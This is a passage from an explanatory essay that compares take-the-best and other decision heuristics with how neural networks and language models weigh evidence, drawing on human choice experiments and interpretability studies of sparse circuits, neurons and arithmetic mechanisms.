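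A system that adds up every cue can thus make almost the same choices in ordinary cases as one that uses a single reason. A network that agreed with take-the-best on 96% of yes/no pairs from natural data would match it no more often than a typical weighted sum does. Pairs on which the two strategies disagree are rare in such data, so a researcher may have to construct them.

### A network as the rival of take-the-best

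Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to infer people's decision rules from their choices. In *What is adaptive about adaptive decision making*, Gloeckner, Hilbig and Jekel (2014) contrast two accounts of how people adapt to different decisions. One is that people switch between several strategies, including take-the-best. The other is that people use a single mechanism for every decision, for which Gloeckner and colleagues propose a small neural network.

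Glöckner and Betsch (2008) make the basic argument for a single mechanism in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*. They accept that people search for information in different ways but doubt that people also combine it by different rules. A system that always picks the option with the highest expected value will make the same choice as take-the-best if it receives only the most important cue. An observer who saw only the search and the choice would wrongly conclude that the system used a one-reason rule.

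Their alternative is the parallel constraint satisfaction model, a network in which cues and options influence each other until the pattern is stable. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, give a version for choosing between two shares on the advice of several experts, where each expert is a cue. It works as follows:

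1. Each expert and each share is a node, with an activation between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. A further node has a constant activation of 1 and feeds the expert nodes. The strength of each of these links is (v − 0.5)ᴾ, where v is the expert's validity and P is a number that can differ from person to person. Subtracting 0.5 removes the success rate of guessing.
2. A link of strength +0.01 connects an expert to a share that the expert recommends, and a link of −0.01 connects the expert to a share that the expert advises against. These links work in both directions. A link of −0.20 between the two shares makes each suppress the other.
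3. In every round, each node's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the strength of the link. The node loses a tenth of its activation and then moves up or down according to this input. The movement shrinks as the node approaches the limit of 1 or −1.
4. The rounds continue until the network is stable. The share with the higher activation is the predicted choice. The gap between the two shares predicts how confident the person will be, and the number of rounds predicts how long the decision will take.

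The exponent P determines how far the cues trade off. Suppose four experts have validities of .80, .70, .65 and .55, and the first recommends share A while the other three recommend share B. With P = 1, the first expert's link has a strength of .30 and the other three links add up to .40, so the model picks B. With P = 3, the first link's strength is .027 and the others add up to about .012, so it picks A. The exponent in the formula that Jagadish and colleagues' AI system devised has the same effect on a weighted sum.

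Because the links work in both directions, the leading option strengthens the cues that support it. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2009) point out in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks* that under a heuristic, the subjective validity of a cue stays fixed while the person decides. In an experiment that Glöckner and Betsch describe, people rated the validity of several cues to city size, thought about how they would decide between two cities, and then rated the cues again. Their ratings shifted, as the network model predicts.

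Like a deep network, the model combines weighted inputs in parallel. However, researchers set its links by formula instead of training them on examples, and each node stands for something a person could name. These differences limit the comparison, so the model's success with human choices is evidence about people but does not show what a trained network has learned.

### Fast weighing in people

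People in a hurry might rely on a single cue, because weighing several seems laborious. *Fast and effective* (Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher, 2018) tested this with 26 people, who each made 600 choices between two job candidates. The candidates had scores on three to five qualities, such as intelligence and creativity, and the participants knew how important each quality was for the job. Under time pressure, participants took about 1.5 seconds per choice and picked the better candidate about 86% of the time.

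Brusovansky and colleagues classified 59% of the participants as using a weighted sum and 29% as using take-the-best. The weighted-sum users were more accurate and no slower.

Brusovansky and colleagues based this classification on choices alone, but response times also supported it, according to *Weighting or besting*, a Psychonomic Society article about the study. Weighted-sum users slowed down when the candidates' totals were close. Take-the-best users slowed down when the candidates tied on the most important quality, as expected if they then had to look at the next one.

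Forst and Glöckner asked whether more time changes how people combine cues. They gave 128 people 60 choices between two shares, with the predictions of four experts and each expert's success rate on screen. They told 67 of them to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds per choice and made the statistically correct choice 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for the deliberate group.

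Forst and Glöckner then looked for the rule that best explained each person's choices, response times and confidence together. The network model was the best explanation for 59% of participants, a weighted sum for 28%, and tallying or take-the-best for 13%. These shares did not differ reliably between the two groups, so people in a hurry did not switch to simpler rules.

The choices alone would have supported a much weaker conclusion, because take-the-best correctly predicted 87% of them, compared with 93% for the network model after it was fitted to each person. Much of the evidence for the network model comes from response times. People took longer when the experts' predictions conflicted, whereas a weighted sum over four experts takes the same number of steps in every task.

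Forst and Glöckner describe the network's way of combining information as compensatory, but a good fit to the network does not by itself show that weaker cues could overturn the strongest one. The fitted value of P averaged 1.70 in the intuitive group and 1.97 in the deliberate group. With P = 2, the links for validities of .80, .70, .65 and .55 have strengths of .09, .04, .0225 and .0025. The first is stronger than the other three combined (.065), and the remaining links also meet Martignon and Hoffrage's condition. A person can therefore take in all four cues and still nearly always side with the best expert, although these strengths do not determine every choice the model predicts, because the model is not a plain sum.

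In both experiments, most people used several cues, and in the job-candidate study they did so within about 1.5 seconds. People, like networks that process their inputs in parallel, can therefore decide quickly without being frugal.

### The cost of looking things up

Defenders of the toolbox reply that these experiments remove the main reason for using a one-reason rule. Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argued in 1999 that tasks without search are unsuitable for testing rules whose central feature is limited search. Reading four symbols from a screen takes almost no effort, but recalling the same facts or asking someone for them takes more.

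*Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022) reviews the evidence on this point. In an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, 44% of participants used take-the-best when they had to recall the cues from memory, but only 20% did so when the cues were on screen. This result supports the objection as a claim about people. The objection also suggests that experiments that show all the cues are the closer human parallel to an ordinary forward pass, in which every input is present from the start and leaving one out saves no look-up.

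But displaying the cues does not always lead people to weigh them. In Pachur's review, which covers only studies that displayed the cues, the share of participants using a noncompensatory rule ranges from 0% to 81%. In one study, airport customs officers had the passenger profiles in front of them, yet take-the-best described the decisions of almost two thirds of the officers better than a compensatory rule did.

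Pachur's explanation is that combining cues itself takes effort. People can take in up to about four objects at a glance but have to count larger groups one by one. In two experiments by Pachur, more people used a noncompensatory rule with eight attributes than with four. Those who still used a compensatory rule with eight took a long time and often made mistakes.

People also adapt their choices to feedback. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues. Participants' choices came to match take-the-best more often when the feedback followed that rule in about 90% of cases, and less often when the feedback followed a weighted sum. A supporter of the single-mechanism account could explain the same change by a shift in P.

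People whose choices match take-the-best may still process the cues it ignores. Pachur notes several studies in which cues ranked below the first discriminating one affected the response times and confidence of people classed as take-the-best users. These people were therefore not frugal in the number of cues they processed, even though their choices were noncompensatory.

In *Fast Weighted Compensatory Information Integration Also in Highly Complex Decisions*, Lisovoj and Glöckner tested 212 people on larger displays, with either 6 or 12 cues. Compensatory rules best described more than 70% of participants at both sizes, and the parallel constraint satisfaction model gave the most accurate predictions. This is compatible with Pachur's result, since one-reason rules can become more common as cues are added and still remain in the minority. But it counts against the idea that people generally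 stop weighing cues once there are too many to take in at a glance.

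## How much information a network uses, counted at five levels

Take-the-best saves look-ups, but an ordinary forward pass takes in every input, so it is less obvious what a neural network could save. Researchers have counted the inputs an answer depends on, the internal features behind it and the operations the computer performs. A comparison with heuristics also has to count the facts a system fetches from outside while deciding and the examples it was trained on. A network can be frugal by some of these counts but not others.

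### Inputs

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured how little of a picture a network needs to keep its answer. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. For each picture, they looked for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen threshold when all the other pixels are replaced with the average value over all images.

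A program finds such a subset by masking each pixel in turn, measuring how far the confidence falls, and permanently masking the pixel that mattered least. It repeats this with the remaining pixels. The last pixels left unmasked form the subset.

On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for 99% confidence. A ResNet18 network classified 95.2% of the test pictures correctly when it received them whole, and 94.8% when it received only the best 5% of each picture, or about 51 pixels. Four people who saw pictures reduced in this way classified 19% correctly. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, a network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels lay mainly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it.

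Take-the-best also reaches its answer from a few cues, but a network that can classify a picture from a few pixels may still use the rest when it has them. The search for those few pixels starts from the whole picture and takes about 525,000 forward passes for 1,024 pixels, because the program tests 1,024 pixels in the first round, 1,023 in the second and so on. The pixels that remain also differ from one picture to the next, whereas take-the-best checks its cues in the same order for every pair. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, the same network scored 10%, no better than guessing.

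A picture can also contain many sufficient subsets of pixels. In Lichtman's election forecast, eight favourable answers out of 13 are enough to predict a win for the governing party. A party with ten favourable answers has 45 different sufficient sets of eight, yet all ten answers count equally. Carter and colleagues found similar redundancy in photographs, where a faster search method selected different pixels that were also sufficient.

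Masking removes opposing evidence too. In the earlier example with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, masking the last three cues is equivalent to the options tying on them, so A wins on its first-cue lead alone. If those three cues all favour B, B wins by 6 to 4. The rule is therefore compensatory, even though the first cue is sufficient when the others are masked.

Masking the other 95% of the pixels raised the ResNet18's average confidence by 1.6 percentage points. If the network had ignored those pixels, its confidence would not have changed. The increase is small, but it suggests that some of the masked pixels had counted against the answer. A more direct test would fill the masked area with pieces of pictures from other classes and see whether the answer changes.

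Different networks also depend on different pixels. A second ResNet18, trained from different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, needed larger subsets than their individual members. The size of a sufficient subset therefore gives some indication of how much evidence a photograph repeats and which part of that evidence a particular network has learned to use, but it does not measure how much of the photograph affects the answer.

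### Features in the final layer

The final layer is easier to study because it computes only a weighted sum of features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested how many of those features the network's answers depend on. Their main network had 2,048 features and sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class, they first kept only the ten features with the largest weights, then kept only the other 2,038.

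They also replaced the final layer with a sparse one, using a method that penalises large weights and drives most weights to zero. The earlier layers, and therefore the features, stayed the same. The new layer used about 20 to 30 features per class. Wong and colleagues did the same with a language network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, keeping the top five features instead of ten.

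| Task and final layer | All features | Top features only | Other features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photographs, sparse layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, ordinary layer | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse layer | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

In the ordinary photograph network, the top ten features alone support most of the correct answers, and so do the remaining two thousand or so, which means the evidence overlaps heavily. In the more extreme case of the film-review network, the five most heavily weighted features alone did little better than a coin toss, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so they explain almost nothing about how the network reaches its answers.

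This matters in practice because lenders often explain a decision by listing its main reasons. Wong and colleagues showed people five features that the photograph network used for an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the network would match best to that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

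The sparse layers show that training spreads evidence over more features than it needs to. Cutting the number of features per class from 2,048 to a few dozen lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and for a network that detects insulting comments, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 77.1%. But only the last step uses fewer features. The earlier layers still compute every feature from the whole picture, and 20 features in a weighted sum can still outweigh each other.

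### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues extended sparsity to a whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

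Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the part of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on the task. A pruning program searched for the smallest set of units that still did the task well when all other units were ablated, which here means fixed at their average values. At the same level of task performance, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well overall. In the reverse test, ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

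One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to where the text must close. The sign of that value determines the answer, so on this task the network comes close to deciding by a single reason.

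Another task was to close a list with one square bracket or, if the list lay inside another list, with two. The circuit needs only seven units and four connections and is frugal in features, but it uses all the preceding text. It detects every opening bracket, averages the result over all the words and symbols so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this averaging to mislead the model. A stray bracket in an earlier comment made it close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list diluted the average until it predicted a single bracket.

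Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that keeping weight-sparse models interpretable remains difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Large language models have billions. Networks can therefore learn to work with few connections, but those in common use have not.

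A later replication on short English sentences confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also gave reason to doubt the circuits themselves. The researcher set a meaningless task, producing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, and pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten units.

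In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The researcher pruned it on sentences whose two names differed in gender, then tested the resulting circuits on sentences whose names shared a gender. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, but many of the circuits were wrong on almost all of them, as they would be if they chose the opposite of the second name's gender.

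Such errors can arise because ablating many units at once puts a network into states that never occur in normal use, and a search can pick out states that happen to give the desired answer. The replication set the ablated units to zero, and setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may produce more faithful circuits. Even so, the size of a pruned circuit shows how small a working mechanism someone can cut out of a network, and the complete network may use a larger one.

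*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests explanations of individual weights across the full range of training text, without pruning for a single task. An automated system found explanations that held up on new text for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. On this evidence, sparse models are easier to interpret, but most of their nonzero weights still lack a short explanation.

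### Neurons in ordinary language models

Ordinary models may contain small circuits too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 neurons, makes a verb agree with its subject. (Neurons here are the units in the layers that alternate with attention.) They measured the model's preference m for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, as in "the parents are" and "the parents is", and used it to define

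faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, C is the model with every neuron outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with all neurons ablated. Completeness uses the same formula, except that the researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the complete model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and 1 point above it when all the model's neurons are ablated. A circuit that produces a gap of 4.8 points by itself has a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If ablating the circuit leaves a gap of 1.2 points, its completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

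About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both measures. But m captures only the choice between two forms of a verb in sentences built from four templates. The other neurons kept their average values and could still help the model produce a verb at all.

Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activity in most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. This raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Their count leaves out the always-active block in each layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that including this block raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

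inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons per token (a word or part of a word) nevertheless rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. As Gemma models grow, they become more frugal by share and less frugal by number. In the contest over 20 data sets, take-the-best looked up 31% of the available cues, a larger share than the biggest Gemma model needs of its neurons, but this came to only 2.4 cues.

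Researchers also disagree about whether a single neuron has a clear meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job.

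If each neuron had a clear role, a network's cues would be easier to name, but its decisions would not necessarily be frugal, since thousands of cues could still contribute to one answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Wong and colleagues similarly found that the evidence for an answer in final layers was spread over many overlapping features.

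### Computation

A dense language model uses all its weights for every token. As a rule of thumb, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token. Attention adds operations, and their number grows with the length of the text, but an easy token takes as many operations as a hard one in the same position.

Much of this work has little effect on the output. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured "critical sparsity", the largest share of a layer's internal values that they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its performance. This share varied between tasks and tended to be higher in larger models.

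A program can save work by dropping small values and skipping the multiplications that depend on them. Szatkowski and colleagues consider this most practical for the values that enter each step of the layer, because it speeds up every part of the layer without an extra network. More values can be dropped in the middle of the layer, but computing the values there exactly takes more than two thirds of the layer's operations. Some methods therefore use a small extra network to guess which of these values matter, and the guesses are occasionally wrong. A person using take-the-best doesn't have to guess, because each cue shows immediately whether to continue.

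Mixture-of-experts models are designed to use only some of their weights for each token. Many of their layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring ones and adds up their weighted outputs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, has about 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for any one token.

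Such a model uses little computation for its size, but it does not save inputs, because the router bases its scores on all the current features. The number of experts per token is usually the same for easy and hard tokens, so the model has no counterpart to the stopping rule. Because the layer adds up the experts' outputs, one expert's contribution can outweigh another's.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the amount of computation per answer can vary, because each extra token requires another forward pass. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested how the length of this reasoning depends on the problem. A model received a list of variables, each either 0 or 1, and the results of several trials. It had to find the two variables that determined the outcome through a logical rule it already knew, such as "both must be 1". The 3,000 problems had 3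 to 16 variables, and so 3 to 120 possible pairs. Each trial has only two possible outcomes, so telling 120 pairs apart takes at least seven trials (2⁶ = 64, 2⁷ = 128).

One natural way to solve such a problem is to check each pair in turn against all the trials. The other is to go through the trials and cross out every pair that conflicts with them, which requires keeping track of all remaining pairs. Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few variables and shifted towards crossing pairs out as the number of variables grew. They shifted less, or hardly at all, when the rule was "exactly one of the two must be 1", under which a single trial usually excludes fewer pairs.

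DeepSeek R1's responses grew longer in proportion to both the number of variables and the number of trials. Hu and colleagues interpret the results as a sensible allocation of effort that emerged without an explicit reward for saving computation. The growth in length is weak evidence for this, because even a program that always checks every pair runs longer on a longer list. The change of method is stronger evidence, although another language model sorted the responses by method and agreed with human judges on only 86% of a test sample. Hu and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that models write more because they struggle to keep track of intermediate results without writing them down.

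Long reasoning can cancel the savings from a sparse design. By the same rule of thumb, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active weights that reasons for 1,000 tokens performs about 6 trillion operations, while a dense model with 8 billion weights that answers in ten tokens performs about 160 billion.

### Look-ups

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions. It often has to fetch its inputs, for example by searching the web, opening files or querying a database, and each call takes time and may cost money. Take-the-best's three rules have direct counterparts here, because the agent needs some way to choose what to look up next, when to stop and what to conclude.

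Hu and colleagues separate the effort of acquiring information from internal computation. They contrast their task with Mouselab, a method psychologists use to study how people balance accuracy against the effort of acquiring information. Mouselab mainly records what people choose to look at. An agent does both kinds of work and can sometimes replace one with the other, for instance by calculating a figure instead of searching for it. Its look-ups are easy to count because the software can record every call.

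A short list of calls does not show that an agent refuses to make trade-offs. Suppose an agent has to say which of two suppliers delivers faster. It has looked up one cue, with a validity of .80, that favours supplier A. Two cues it has not looked up, each with a validity of .70, also distinguish the suppliers. If the suppliers were equally likely to be faster at the outset and the cues err independently, A now has an 80% chance of being faster. If one of the remaining cues favoured B, that chance would fall to 63%, and A would still be the better choice. If both favoured B, it would fall to 42%, and the agent should switch to B.

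The agent can check the second cue and go on to the third only if the second favours B. This takes 1.38 look-ups on average and raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 82.6%, a gain worth $2.60. The extra search is worthwhile if each look-up costs $1, for an average total of $1.38, but not if each costs $3, for an average total of $4.14.

An agent that follows this calculation behaves like take-the-best when the penalty for each look-up is high, but lets two weaker cues overturn a stronger one when the penalty is low. With the higher penalty, it would look up one cue and choose A, just as take-the-best would, so its recorded behaviour would not reveal which strategy it used. Glöckner and Betsch raised the same problem for people, who can search only a few cues and still combine what they find in a compensatory way. A researcher could tell the two strategies apart by giving the agent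 the remaining cues without a penalty and checking whether two unfavourable ones change its choice.

An agent can also depart from take-the-best by choosing its next query based on what it has just read, rather than following a fixed order. Earlier results also usually remain in the text that the language model processes, so they can affect the final answer even if they did not end the search. If a developer allows an agent only five calls, a search that ends at the fifth reflects that limit more than the agent's own stopping rule.

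### Training data

Critics object that take-the-best looks frugal only because the count leaves out the work of ranking the cues. Calculating all the validities for the German cities requires 747 cue values (nine for each of 83 cities) as well as the populations. Comparing every pair of cities on every cue takes 30,627 comparisons. Doing all this to judge a single pair would save no work.

One reply is that the ranking has to be learned only once. Take-the-best saved about 14 look-ups per decision in the simulation with these cities, so after about 53 decisions the savings equal the 747 values used to learn the ranking. Regression also needs the cue values of its training cases, so the objection does not favor it over take-the-best.

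Defenders also reply that people need not work out the ranking themselves. A doctor who uses the decision tree for heart attack patients can take the order of the questions from the researchers who designed it. This saves the doctor work, but somebody still had to collect the data. A rough order may also be enough. In the contest over 20 data sets, Minimalist's random order lowered accuracy on new cases by only six percentage points, although Minimalist still requires information about whether each cue indicates a higher or lower value.

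The same replies apply to networks. A network is trained once, and the computation this takes is spread over every later use. Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer needs few features per class, but those features came from a network trained on about 1.28 million photographs. Weight-sparse transformers use few connections, but training them takes far more computation than usual. Like take-the-best, a network may need extensive learning before it can be frugal in use.

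The amounts of data differ enormously. In the homelessness example, Gigerenzer and colleagues used data from 25 cities to rank six cues. But take-the-best started with six facts that researchers had already chosen as relevant, while the photograph network started with raw pixels and had to learn which combinations of them could serve as cues. A fair comparison would also count the experience that went into choosing those six facts, which nobody has done.

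## Many narrow rules added together: arithmetic in language models

The best-known evidence that language models rely on heuristics, meaning narrow rules tied to patterns in the input, comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure or a memorised table of answers. Most of the details concern Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, which gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300. It treats each whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the complete answer in one forward pass.

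### From 226 − 68 to 158

To find the parts of the model that matter, Nikankin and colleagues ran it on one prompt while replacing a single part's output with what the same part produces for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A part is important if this swap lowers the probability of 158 or raises that of 38. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. Neurons in the first layer add facts about each number. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68.
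2. A few attention heads, the units that perform attention, copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the equals sign at the end of the prompt. Six heads are enough for subtraction.
3. From about layer 16 onwards, neurons respond to patterns in this combined information. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
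4. The contributions of all the active neurons add up, and the number with the highest score becomes the answer.

Other neurons respond to results with a particular remainder, such as those divisible by 8, or to particular digits. One responds when the two numbers are equal and raises the score of 0 in subtraction. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers, for example when the first is even, often pass information to later neurons instead of favouring particular answers.

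Four invented rules show how such patterns can single out one number. There are 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180. Six of them leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and only two of those six, 158 and 173, leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A rule about the middle digit separates these two. If each rule gives one point to every number that fits it, the scores are:

| Rule | 158 | 153 | 173 | 168 |
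|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle digit 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No rule identifies 158 by itself, but 158 is the only number that fits all four.

### Switching the neurons off

Llama3-8B can answer arithmetic questions correctly using about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, when all the other neurons in the later layers are fixed at their average values. Across 16 layers, this is about 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation are unique to it.

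Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one recognisable pattern. For each pattern, they compared the prompts that fit it with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron had the strongest effect. The neuron counted as a match if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%.

They then switched off all the neurons of one rule type at a time. On prompts that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. The model still solved most of the affected problems because other rules supported the right answer, and because some neurons had not responded to every prompt that fitted their pattern. Switching off neurons from several matching rule types together did far more damage than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply.

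In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of rules does not seem to explain the errors. The matching neurons for those problems gave slightly less total support to the right answer, because they responded too weakly or did little to raise its score.

### Narrow parts, compensatory whole

In this account, each neuron is simple and narrow, like a heuristic. To compare the whole mechanism with take-the-best, we can treat each possible answer as an option and each active neuron as a cue that favours some answers over others.

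Suppose a neuron for results between 170 and 200 misfires and adds 3 points to 173. Three weaker neurons add points to 158. The one for a middle digit of 5 adds 2 points, and those for even results and for a last digit of 8 add 1 each. The sum favours 158 by 4 to 3, whereas take-the-best would follow the strongest neuron and answer 173.

The experiments that switched off rule types do not prove that weak rules ever overturn a strong one in this way. A person using take-the-best can also lose the best cue and still choose correctly, if the next cue points the same way. The analysis of wrong answers is more useful for comparing the mechanism with tallying. If the model just counted matching rules, problems with more of them should be easier, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons and less total support. This fits a weighted sum better than a tally. The evidence is modest, because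 the difference in support was slight and the measurement left out support for rival answers.

Of the three rules, the mechanism most resembles a weighted sum, but the items summed are patterns the network has detected, and the strength of each contribution varies from prompt to prompt. Some neurons affect the answer only through later neurons. The phrase "bag of heuristics" describes the parts of this mechanism but not the compensatory way they combine.

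In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on cases in which two cues conflict. They asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Here 110 cm has the larger number, but 1.2 m has the larger unit and is the right answer.

For pairs of similar lengths, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in one Qwen3 model's preferences. Two yes/no cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. When Sasaki and colleagues altered the model's internal representations of the differences in number and unit, its answers shifted in the predicted direction more reliably than when they altered its representation of the two lengths on a common scale.

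Two yes/no cues cannot reveal a trade-off, because the one with the larger weight wins whenever they conflict. The evidence for a trade-off comes from the easier pairs. When 5,000 cm or 3 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the length in centimetres has the larger number and the length in metres has the larger unit. But 5,000 cm is longer than 1.2 m and 3 cm is shorter, so a model that always followed the same cue would get one of the pairs wrong. The Qwen3 model was usually right when the lengths differed greatly, and its errors clustered where the two cues nearly cancelled out. A large enough lead on either cue could therefore outweigh a smaller lead on the other.

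### A rule that leaves out a digit

Some models write numbers one digit at a time, from left to right, which makes addition awkward because carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255, 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the middle sum from 9 to 10. This produces another carry, which makes the first digit of the answer 4 instead of 3.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that such models look only one digit ahead. When the middle digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry into the first digit, and when they add up to 10 or more, there is always one. When they add up to exactly 9, looking one digit ahead is not enough to determine whether there is a carry. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with the first digit in precisely these cases.

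Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and somewhat above Mistral's 94.6%. Their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. But ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so with random digits the rule should be right 95% of the time, which is closer to Mistral's accuracy than to Gemma's. The pattern of errors is therefore stronger evidence than the overall accuracy.

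This rule is closer to a fast-and-frugal heuristic than the neurons in Llama3-8B are, because it ignores a digit that would help predict the answer. But it saves no look-ups, since the last digits are already in the prompt. When four numbers are added, a carry can be as large as 3, and the rule has to guess for 9 of the 37 possible sums of the middle digits. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of terms increased.

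### The same neurons in words and code

A narrow rule might work only for sums written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons by importance in each format and found that the rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In the later layers, the shared neurons were enough to preserve most of the models' performance, and switching them off severely reduced it.

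The models often solved a problem in one format and failed it in another. Llama3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code but 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from a successful attempt into a failed attempt at the same calculation. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

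They conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures arise when its neurons have the wrong activity. The transfer experiment alone is weaker evidence for this, because neurons this late in the network may already carry the answer. Copying their activity could then transfer the answer even if the two formats compute it differently.

The neurons' roles were also only partly stable across formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. These figures are far above chance, and many of the remaining neurons kept some of their families. A rule can thus cover a narrow set of numbers and still apply to several ways of writing a problem.

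### Rules for a board game

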